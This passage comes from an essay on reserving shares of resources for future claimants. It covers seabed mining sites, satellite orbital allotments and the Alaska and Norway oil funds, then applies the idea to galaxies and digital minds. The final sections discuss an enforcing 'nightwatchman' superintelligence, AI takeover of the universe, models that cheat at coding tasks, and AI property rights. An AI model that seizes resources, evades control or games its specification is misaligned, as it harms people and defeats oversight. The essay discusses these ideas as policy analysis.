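In 2026 the Enterprise still does not operate independently, and an interim Director General within the Authority works on its behalf. In the year to March 2026 this work included drafting model terms for joint ventures, attending industry conferences and holding a webinar for member states. Under the 1994 agreement, the Authority's Council must consider making the Enterprise independent once the Council approves someone else's plan for commercial mining or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. But the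 Council has not finished the rules for commercial mining, and no one can mine under its authority without them.

Private companies have meanwhile gained access to the reserved sites. A company may apply for a site if a developing state sponsors it, which means the state vouches for the company and supervises it. In 2011 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by the Pacific island of Nauru, signed a contract to explore about 75,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed. Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), sponsored by Tonga, signed a contract for an area of similar size six months later. Both are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC), a firm founded in Canada.

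It is debatable whether the reserve reached the right people. Nauru has about 12,000 inhabitants and could not have explored the deep Pacific alone, so a partnership may be the only way it could benefit. If mining begins, Nauru can expect fees from the company, but most of the profit would go to TMC's investors, who are not the latecomers the drafters had in mind. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that poor sponsors have the same duty as rich ones to supervise their contractors, partly to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient state.

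TMC has since turned to the United States, which never joined the Convention. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) explains that TMC's American subsidiary has applied for permits under a 1980 US law, for many of the same areas covered by the company's contracts with the Authority. In July 2025, the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was still keeping to those contracts. In June 2026, NORI and TOML took the Authority to the Tribunal, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate. Their decision does not bind the United States, which had still not decided on the permits that month.

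The reservation can also expire. If the Enterprise does not apply to work a reserved site within 15 years, the contractor that gave up the site may apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a joint venture. The 15-year period runs from the reservation or from the start of the Enterprise's independent work, whichever is later. The Enterprise has never become independent, so the period has not started for any of its sites. Using the later date was sensible, because a deadline that ran from the reservation alone would have given states a reason to keep the Enterprise weak.

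### Places in orbit

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. Satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies interfere with one another, which limits how many can fit in this orbit. In the early decades, countries got positions by applying first, and developing countries feared that few good positions would remain by the time they could afford a satellite.

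In 1988 the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, adopted a plan for some frequency bands. The plan is meant to guarantee all countries fair access in practice. According to ITU's *Reports called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), the allotment reserved for each country consists of an orbital position, 800 MHz of bandwidth and a service area limited to the country's own territory.

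A country must convert its allotment into an assignment, a registered entry for a specific system, before a satellite can use it. According to ITU training material, a country may also register an additional system elsewhere and still keep its allotment. If a country cancels a converted assignment, under ITU rules the position returns to the plan in that country's name, so a later generation can use it for another satellite.

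Very few countries have used their allotments. By May 2023, governments had converted 9 of the 234 allotments in the lower frequency bands and 15 of the 233 in the higher ones (ITU, 2023). These belonged to ten countries, none of them African: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States.

Most operators preferred additional systems, which can cover many countries, because a satellite that is allowed to serve only one small country rarely earns back its cost. The same ITU figures show 126 registered networks in the higher bands, most of them additional systems. France had filed 28, including 12 for the satellite organisation Eutelsat, and Russia had filed 17 of its own. The entitlement still exists, but the plan assumes ground antennas 2.7 or 5.5 metres wide, depending on the band, and customers now commonly use much smaller ones.

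When a country proposed an additional satellite system that would interfere with others' allotments, affected countries that did not object in time counted as having agreed. By May 2023 this "implicit agreement" had worsened 23 allotments in the higher frequency bands. The ITU's standard is a signal 21 decibels stronger than the interference, or about 126 times as strong. At the worst-affected place in Malawi, the interference would have been about eight times as strong as the signal. Malawi still had its reserved position, but a satellite there could not have served the whole country properly.

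Most allotments were degraded much less than this, and the ITU's members have begun to repair the damage. At a conference in late 2023, they tightened the rules on implicit agreement and gave countries a way to restore degraded allotments. Two countries had used it by March 2025. A related plan for broadcasting satellites had fared worse. The ITU's members invited 55 countries to apply for replacement positions, 45 did so, and 41 had obtained them by the end of the 2023 conference. These countries all had governments that could complain, but latecomers who do not exist yet cannot, so a reserve that treated silence as consent would not protect them.

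Countries that joined the ITU after 1988 are the closest this case has to true latecomers. The plan has a procedure for giving them an allotment, but each request has to fit around what others already have. Between 2020 and 2021, seven newer members asked for one: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Georgia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia and South Sudan. Every proposed allotment conflicted with someone else's system or allotment, and the ITU warned that additional systems were making free positions harder to find.

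The applicants and Slovenia then jointly submitted ITU's *Inclusion in the fixed-satellite service plan (Appendix 30B Plan) of new allotments* (2023) to the conference that autumn. By March 2025 none of them was on the ITU's list of members without an allotment. Most latecomers had received one by then, though it took more than thirty years. Seven members were still on the list, including Estonia, Eritrea and Timor-Leste, and the State of Palestine also lacked an allotment. Members without an allotment may have their territory removed from other countries' service areas, and an ITU resolution urges everyone else to make the utmost effort to accommodate them.

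### Oil money in Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway reserved money from their oil instead of the oil itself. Oil can benefit only the people alive when somebody burns or sells it. A government that sells the oil and invests the proceeds can pay an income to people born long after the wells run dry.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, and since 1982 it has used part of the earnings to pay every eligible resident the same yearly dividend. Babies qualify, and people who move to Alaska can qualify after living there for a full calendar year.

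The founders' first plan was less generous to latecomers. A 1980 law would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050 for 1979, while someone who had arrived a year before would have received $50. Two recent arrivals, Ronald and Patricia Zobel, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the law because it divided citizens into classes according to how long they had lived in the state. Equal dividends began that year, at $1,000 each.

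Norway's parliament created its fund in 1990, and the first money arrived in 1996. The state pays in all of its net income from oil and gas, whereas Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its royalties. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each inhabitant. The government transfers money from the fund to the state budget rather than paying dividends to individuals, so later Norwegians benefit through hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes.

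Norway and Alaska limit withdrawals differently. Since 2001, Norway's governments have followed a guideline that spending should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4% until 2017 and have estimated it at 3% since then. Under the guideline, they can spend more in a recession and are expected to spend less in good years. Alaska has had a statutory limit since 2018. It is now 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, and it covers both dividends and public services.

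The percentage a fund pays out each year matters to people born later. If a fund earns 3% after inflation and pays out 3%, it keeps its value indefinitely. If it earns 4% and pays out 5%, it shrinks by about 1% a year and loses half its value in 69 years. Alaska's 5% limit therefore protects later generations only if the fund's investments earn 5% after inflation, which is a demanding target.

Even a fund that keeps its value pays each person less if the population grows. Let *r* be the yearly return after inflation, *d* the share paid out each year and *g* the rate of population growth. The payment per person changes by roughly *r* − *d* − *g* a year, so it stays level only if *d* = *r* − *g*. With a 4% return and 0.5% population growth, the fund can pay out 3.5% a year. If the population grows faster than the fund earns, later people receive less however small the payout is.

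Alaskans defend the dividend fiercely because they get the money directly. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. But when oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and the state supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on what the legislature decides each year. Since then, legislators have argued every year over how to split the money between dividends and services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the older formula, which is still law, would have given nearly four times as much.

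The quarrel in Alaska is mostly about how to share the money among people who are already there. Latecomers face a bigger danger if legislators satisfy both sides by withdrawing more than the 5% limit allows, which they could do because the limit is only an ordinary law. The constitution would still protect the principal, but legislators could spend the accumulated earnings.

Norway's fund has no comparable protection in the constitution, so a simple majority in parliament could spend all of it. Broad agreement between the main parties has restrained politicians, together with the guideline, which anyone can check. The fund has also grown so quickly that governments could spend more every few years without breaking the guideline. The 2024 and 2025 budgets stayed below 3%, yet the fund paid for about a fifth or more of public spending. A long fall in share prices would be a harder test, because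 keeping to 3% would then mean cutting services that people had come to expect.

### Who decided, who guarded, and who benefited

| | Who the latecomers were | Who guarded their share | Did it reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native shares | Natives born after 18 December 1971 | Nobody at first, then existing shareholders | Where shareholders voted for it, or through relatives |
| Seabed sites | Developing countries, directly or through the Enterprise | The Seabed Authority | Some sites went to sponsored companies, but nobody has earned anything from commercial mining |
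| Satellite plan | Countries with no satellites yet, and later members | The ITU and its members | Nearly all have an allotment, but few use it |
| Alaska's fund | All later residents | The constitution for the principal, the legislature for earnings | Yes, in cash |
| Norway's fund | Later inhabitants | Parliament and the finance ministry | Yes, through the state budget |

The two Alaskan schemes are useful to compare because they began within five years of each other and some families belong to both. A baby born to Native shareholders in 2026 can expect the same Permanent Fund dividend as everyone else, without anyone having to vote on it. The same baby gets shares in a Native corporation only if a majority of the voting power has already chosen to admit descendants, or if a relative passes some on. The Permanent Fund's founders included newcomers automatically, so existing members would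 have had to organise to exclude them. The Native scheme left newcomers out, and half a century later their supporters have still not got them admitted everywhere.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the starting rule. One more baby reduces about 600,000 dividends by a fraction of a cent each, while opening a corporation's rolls can add thousands of people at once. But this difference also depends on the starting rule, because if the corporations had admitted babies from 1972 onwards, shareholders would never have had to vote on admitting such a large group.

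In all five schemes, latecomers depended on people who stood to gain from giving them less. Native shareholders voted on whether to dilute their own shares. The countries whose companies might have competed with the Enterprise decided whether to finance it. Governments with satellites helped write the rules on interference. Trust lawyers try to avoid this conflict of interest by appointing a guardian for unborn grandchildren. Latecomers did better where someone with less to lose could overrule the existing owners. The Supreme Court did so in the Zobels' case, while Congress reopened the Native settlement but left the decision to shareholders.

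A right to a resource was also worth much less without the means to use it. Nauru had access to a mine site but needed a foreign company to explore it, and Malawi had an orbital position but no satellite. Alaska's dividend avoids this problem because anyone can spend cash. Someone who inherited a claim to a distant galaxy might be unable to benefit from it unless the reserve also paid for probes or let them rent the galaxy out.

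### How space and digital minds differ

The Native corporations asked people to share with their own children and grandchildren, and many did. The owners of galaxies might feel no such tie to a digital mind that a stranger's company designed. Congress could also change the settlement after sixteen years because it still had power over the land and the shareholders. A government might not have that power over galaxies and their owners.

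Unlike future minds, most of the latecomers to the seabed already existed in 1982, as states whose diplomats helped negotiate the Convention that protected them. The two halves of a seabed site are also close together and hold similar ore, so the applicant can survey both before anyone chooses. Nobody can visit two galaxies before dividing them, and their value may depend on what later minds want to do there.

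Orbital positions can be reused, unlike a star's energy. When a satellite fails, another can replace it, so an early user takes little from a later one. The ITU also gains members very slowly. It has fewer than 200 member states, and existing governments largely control which new states they recognise.

The oil funds work because Alaska and Norway are small parts of a large world economy. They sell oil to outsiders and buy shares in companies everywhere, so the money grows even though the oil does not. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders to sell its galaxies to. It could use energy from some of them to build things that last, but it couldn't exchange them all for other assets and live on the income.

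Most importantly, none of these schemes had to deal with claimants who can be copied at will. People in Alaska and Norway have children slowly, bear much of the cost themselves, and cannot create a thousand new adult claimants overnight. New countries appear even less often. The founders could ignore how many latecomers there would be because they could expect the number to change by at most a few per cent a year.

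The seabed contracts show how someone can gain extra claims without representing more people. The usual limit for a nodule contract is 75,000 square kilometres. TMC holds almost twice that in reserved areas because it owns two companies with different sponsors. It had to buy or found each company and keep a government willing to sponsor it, which takes years, whereas copying a digital mind might take minutes.

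Alaska divides its dividend equally by headcount, so Clara could exploit it too. If 600,000 residents shared $600 million and she added 600,000 copies of herself, everyone's dividend would fall from $1,000 to $500, and she and her copies would collect about $300 million a year. The residence requirement would delay the copies' dividends by only a year, and lifetime shares like Sealaska's would not help, because the copies might never die. Alaska would need a creator-pays rule or a limit on copies.

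## What would waiting cost, and could a reserve last?

A reserve for people and digital minds who arrive over the next few thousand years would have to stay open for about that long. Some people object that the galaxies would go to waste in the meantime, and others say that nobody could protect them. The first objection assumes that a galaxy without an owner must be empty.

### Unowned or unused?

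Nobody owns the high seas, but ships cross them and trawlers fish in them. People could use a reserve without owning it in several ways:

- *Surveying.* Probes map the reserved galaxies and send back what they find, so that later claimants know what they are dividing.
- *Caretaking.* Machines travel to a galaxy and wait there. Even after the galaxy had passed out of Earth's reach, they could start the programs of digital minds that they had brought along.
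- *Leasing.* People live around a reserved star for a fixed term and then leave.
- *Harvesting in trust.* Trustees collect a star's energy and store it, or spend it on something that latecomers will use.

Surveying and caretaking would take almost nothing from latecomers. Even a thousand-year lease on all the Sun's light would use only one five-millionth of what remains in its main phase. But forty generations could live on the leased territory in that time, and the last of them would be latecomers themselves, with a better claim to stay than most. So trustees who allowed settlement would in practice be choosing who got the reserve.

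A ban on using space would probably meet more resistance than a ban on owning it. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) reports that NASA's head has promised roughly $20 billion over seven years for a base at the Moon's south pole, and that SpaceX's stock-market filing describes lunar factories that would build satellites from local materials. 80,000 Hours warns that serious delay can require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments fear that rivals will get ahead.

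Forethought still thinks people might want to postpone large-scale extraction and settlement to keep their options open. A commenter on Forethought's nightwatchman proposal suggests a gentler version, in which everyone's resources grow in tenfold steps and people study the results of each step before taking the next. By the commenter's count, about seven more steps would bring people to their share of the Sun's total output, so humanity could grow much richer before anyone left the solar system.

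### The cost of a real delay

If nobody sends anything to the reserved galaxies, some of them will pass out of reach. Ord calculates that the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, and puts the number of galaxies lost at about three a year. For longer delays, the losses are:

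| Delay | Part of the endowment lost | Galaxies lost | Loss from an equal share of 250 billion stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 | 50 stars |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 300 | 5,000 stars |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 3,000 | 50,000 stars |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million | 50 million stars |

The loss reaches 1% after about 50 million years and 20% after a billion. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the same yearly rate to argue against haste.

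Waiting could even increase the number of galaxies people can reach, if better engines made their ships faster. A ship's range is proportional to its average speed, and the number of galaxies within range grows with the cube of the range. Ships that averaged 51% of the speed of light instead of 50% could reach about 6% more galaxies, which is more than people would lose by waiting 250 million years for the better engines.

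The most distant galaxies are always the first to pass out of reach, so some parties might lose more than others. If the present parties took everything near Earth, as in the proposal to release space in shells, the whole loss would fall on latecomers.

These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Ord explains that if it grew stronger, expansion would eventually tear galaxies apart, and a civilisation that waited might run out of time. If it weakened enough, there would be no limit on how many galaxies people could reach. Current measurements fit a constant value to within about 10%.

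### Starlight and "astronomical waste"

Stars also burn their fuel while nobody collects the energy. In 2003 Bostrom calculated how many lives this might prevent, in an argument known as "astronomical waste". He took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain 10¹³ stars and supposed that the resources around each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. If a human-like mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. A century's delay would therefore mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second of delay. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

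Bostrom argued that people who want the greatest total benefit should worry more about extinction than about delay, even if they might otherwise see a reserve as a catastrophe. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades or centuries would waste a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

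This supports waiting only if the wait makes disaster less likely or helps people act better afterwards. Waiting while trustees forgot about the reserve would achieve neither. Bostrom also noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people has more reason to hurry, since they may die before they benefit. That is a reason to release the first tranche early, but it matters little for galaxies that present people would never have received.

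The wasted light is also a small part of a star's energy. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass, at least 57 times as much. If engineers learn to do this, a star whose light has gone unused for a million years will still have nearly all its value. Even if they don't, a century of lost light from a star like the Sun is about one part in 50 million of the light it has left, about the same as the loss from cosmic expansion.

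Saving energy until much later may even be worthwhile. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and space is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background temperature will be about a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computing. Other researchers dispute this strategy, and it may be impossible to build computers that work at such temperatures. The calculation still weakens the assumption that energy is worth most to whoever uses it first.

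### Why trustees would be tempted

Holding resources in reserve loses so little of them that the reserve's survival depends mainly on the people in charge of it. Imagine 100 galaxies meant for ten generations of ten people, with one galaxy for each person. The first generation takes its ten, leaving 90. Members of the second can take one each or nine each, and nobody from the later generations is there to object.

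Even trustees with good intentions have a reason to give in. If the second generation expects the third to take everything, its restraint will enrich only the third. Each generation must trust all the later ones. If there is a 1% chance in each generation that somebody breaks up the reserve, the reserve has a 67% chance of lasting 40 generations, or about a thousand years, but less than a 2% chance of lasting 400 generations.

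Trustees could also exploit or change the definition of who qualifies. If the founders reserve galaxies for "anyone who comes into existence after 2040", every human alive in 2170 will qualify, unless people live much longer than they do now. Those people could divide the whole reserve among themselves without breaking the rule, and leave nothing for people born in 2200. Trustees could also narrow the class by declaring that digital minds are not conscious, or that all copies of a program are one claimant. They might sincerely believe either claim, but both would increase their own shares.

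### An experiment with five players and 100 units

Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak studied the temptation to use up a shared resource in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). They recruited people online and put them in groups of five, each representing a generation. A group began with a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, an average of ten each, the pool refilled to 100 for the next group. If the group took more, every later group got nothing.

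When players decided separately, only four of 18 pools survived the first generation, and those four were soon gone too. About two thirds of the players took ten units or fewer, but a minority took much more and ruined the pools for later players.

In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone had to take the median of the five votes. Groups then consistently sustained the pool. If two thirds of people are restrained, a random group of five has a 13% chance of having no greedy members, but a 79% chance of having a restrained majority. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back as long as others did.

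The vote had to bind all five players. When it bound only three, the other two could undo the result. If the three took 10 units each and the other two took 20 each, the total was 70, and the next generation got nothing. For a reserve in space, the unbound players might be a country outside the treaty or a company whose probes had already left.

The experiment is encouraging because it shows that a majority may choose restraint, but its conditions made restraint relatively easy. Greedy players could take at most twice the sustainable amount, while the second generation in the example above could take nine times its share. The sums were small, the pool refilled completely, and the next generation consisted of other humans much like the players. Each group also voted afresh, so the result provides little evidence about whether one generation can impose restraint on the next.

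### Constitutions, expiry dates and trust law

Founders could protect the reserve from an ordinary majority. Constitutions often require two thirds of legislators to agree to a change, and a few forbid certain changes altogether. Germany's Basic Law, for example, rules out any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. A similar clause might forbid shrinking the reserve.

Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves, and Congress imposed the ban on the first day it could. Without the expiry date, the protection might have lasted much longer. Constitutions are also fragile. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that about half of them end within 19 years.

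*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends expiry clauses, which are the reverse of entrenchment. They let people correct mistakes, but their effect on latecomers depends on what expires. If the reserve lapses unless legislators renew it every 20 years, it needs 50 renewals to last a thousand years. Even if each renewal has a 98% chance of success, the chance that all 50 succeed is only 36%. If private grants lapse instead, and the galaxies return to the reserve, latecomers benefit whenever legislators fail to agree. The present parties would resist that version, and owners who had already left might ignore it.

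Trust law has long limited how far the dead can control property. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, a gift is void unless it is certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the giver made it. A gift to "my descendants born in the year 3000" would fail. A 2009 law replaced this test with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts in England and Wales, while some American states, including South Dakota, let trusts last forever. If the old rule counted digital minds as people, its time limit might never expire, because a digital mind alive when the gift was made might never die.

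Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about £600,000 to grow untouched until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. Contemporaries feared that the fund would become dangerously large, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such trusts. When the trust ended in the 1850s, legal costs and poor management had left the heirs little more than the original sum.

Critics of perpetual trusts complain that one generation ties up resources that its successors may need for other purposes. This complaint applies most strongly to a founder who dictates how latecomers must use their galaxies. A reserve that leaves the use open restricts the generations in between but gives latecomers more choice. Permanent private ownership would restrict all later generations, especially if the owners never died.

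### An AI system on every probe

All these devices rely on courts, legislatures or police close enough to act. News of a theft in a distant galaxy might take millions of years to reach them. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. Ord calculates that a probe could reach 20 billion galaxies but could get a report back to Earth from only about two billion of them.

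Forethought's proposal for a "nightwatchman" on every probe would put the enforcer on the spot. This superintelligent AI would work roughly like this:

1. It keeps enough power over the new settlement that nobody there could defeat it, and monitors heavy industry and any new superintelligence.
2. It stops anyone from sending out further probes unless each carries a copy of the nightwatchman.
3. It prevents a short list of serious wrongs, such as seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale, or triggering a physical process that could destroy the universe.
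4. It leaves the settlers to govern themselves in everything else.
5. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote.

This scheme could easily include a reserve, since nightwatchmen could turn back any probe aimed at a reserved galaxy. The nightwatchmen would need to be in place from the beginning. Forethought warns that settlers who left first might outrun or overpower an enforcer sent after them.

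Forethought wants the expected number of failures across the whole future to be well below one. With 2 × 10²¹ stars to watch, the chance of failure at each star must be far below one in 2 × 10²¹. Protecting a reserve from theft requires less reliability, because latecomers could tolerate losing some galaxies. But one settlement that escaped control could go on to seize many more galaxies.

Forethought's own first worry is that the scheme would lock in a bad code. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral and social progress, but people will find loopholes in or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. For latecomers, much would depend on how the code defined a claimant. If it recognised only biological humans, nightwatchmen might enforce that mistake in billions of galaxies long after everyone on Earth had come to regard digital minds as people.

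Updates could correct such a mistake only where messages still arrived, and as the universe expands, distant settlements will stop receiving them from the centre. Trustees could write the release dates into the code before launch, but then nobody could postpone a release whose terms turned out to be unfair. If they relied on later instructions instead, a forged message might open the reserve early, and people who copied themselves might outvote everyone else.

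A second worry is that every nightwatchman could share the same bug. Using different designs would reduce that danger, but each new design adds another chance of a flaw. If each of ten independent designs has a 1% chance of a serious defect, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is defective and almost no chance that all of them are. Diversity is worth that risk for a reserve, because losing a tenth of the galaxies is much better than losing all of them. It may not be worth the risk if the goal is to prevent the destruction of the universe, because one failure would be enough to allow it.

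The scheme would also require extensive surveillance. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted out of contact, though they could then no longer prevent mass suffering within a galaxy. It also says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the systems would enforce only the narrow code. No one can give such guarantees for today's AI models.

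### Would anyone honour the division?

The nightwatchman proposal assumes that people can make a superintelligence enforce human rules. *On owning galaxies* argues that this is wishful thinking. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only while someone with enough power upholds them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligence could take the universe in the same way, or persuade humans to sign it over. Even if many AIs agreed to respect one another's property, they would have no obvious reason to include humans.

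The essay also doubts that a *benevolent* AI would respect current holdings, because it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived. Humans might not respect them either. In an online discussion of what galaxies would cost, one participant predicted that if early buyers got them too cheaply, whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes.

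Scott Alexander's reply to the essay describes the survival of property as one of several possible outcomes. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI turns against its makers. But companies now train models to follow a written specification, much as a good remote worker follows instructions, and he thinks there may be little time to change this approach before superintelligence. Systems trained this way would obey the law and advise existing governments, so money and ownership could survive. Other commenters answered that models that cheat at programming tasks have not really absorbed their specifications, and that a company might train its AI to serve the company at everyone else's expense.

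In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi suggests giving AIs property of their own. He argues that they would then come to rely on property rights and would not want to undermine them by robbing humans. *The case for AI property rights* explains that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next if it becomes normal. This is a reasonable account of why strong parties often leave weaker ones alone, but it fails if AIs can clearly distinguish their own property from that of humans, as European settlers often did with the land of Indigenous peoples.

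If Assadi's argument is right, present shares would be safer than a reserve. Taking a galaxy from its owner threatens every other owner's title, but dividing an unowned one does not. Owners can also move in, build defences and trade with their neighbours, while a reserve has only its trustees. AIs might defend the reserve if they expected their own successors to benefit, but they might then want to exclude future humans.

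Doubts about fairness affect present shares more than they affect a reserve. A later government or a benevolent AI that agreed with *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* might cancel a first division based on wealth, but it would have less reason to cancel a reserve that had not yet favoured anyone. If an AI with no regard for human claims took over, both the present shares and the reserve would be worthless.

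The risk of failure makes a reserve a worse deal for the present parties, who would give up galaxies that latecomers might never receive. If a reserve of 90% had a one-in-five chance of surviving, it would deliver 18% of the endowment on average. But people who broke it up in the year 3000 would be latecomers too, born nearly a thousand years after the first division. The losers would be anyone they shut out and everyone who came after them.
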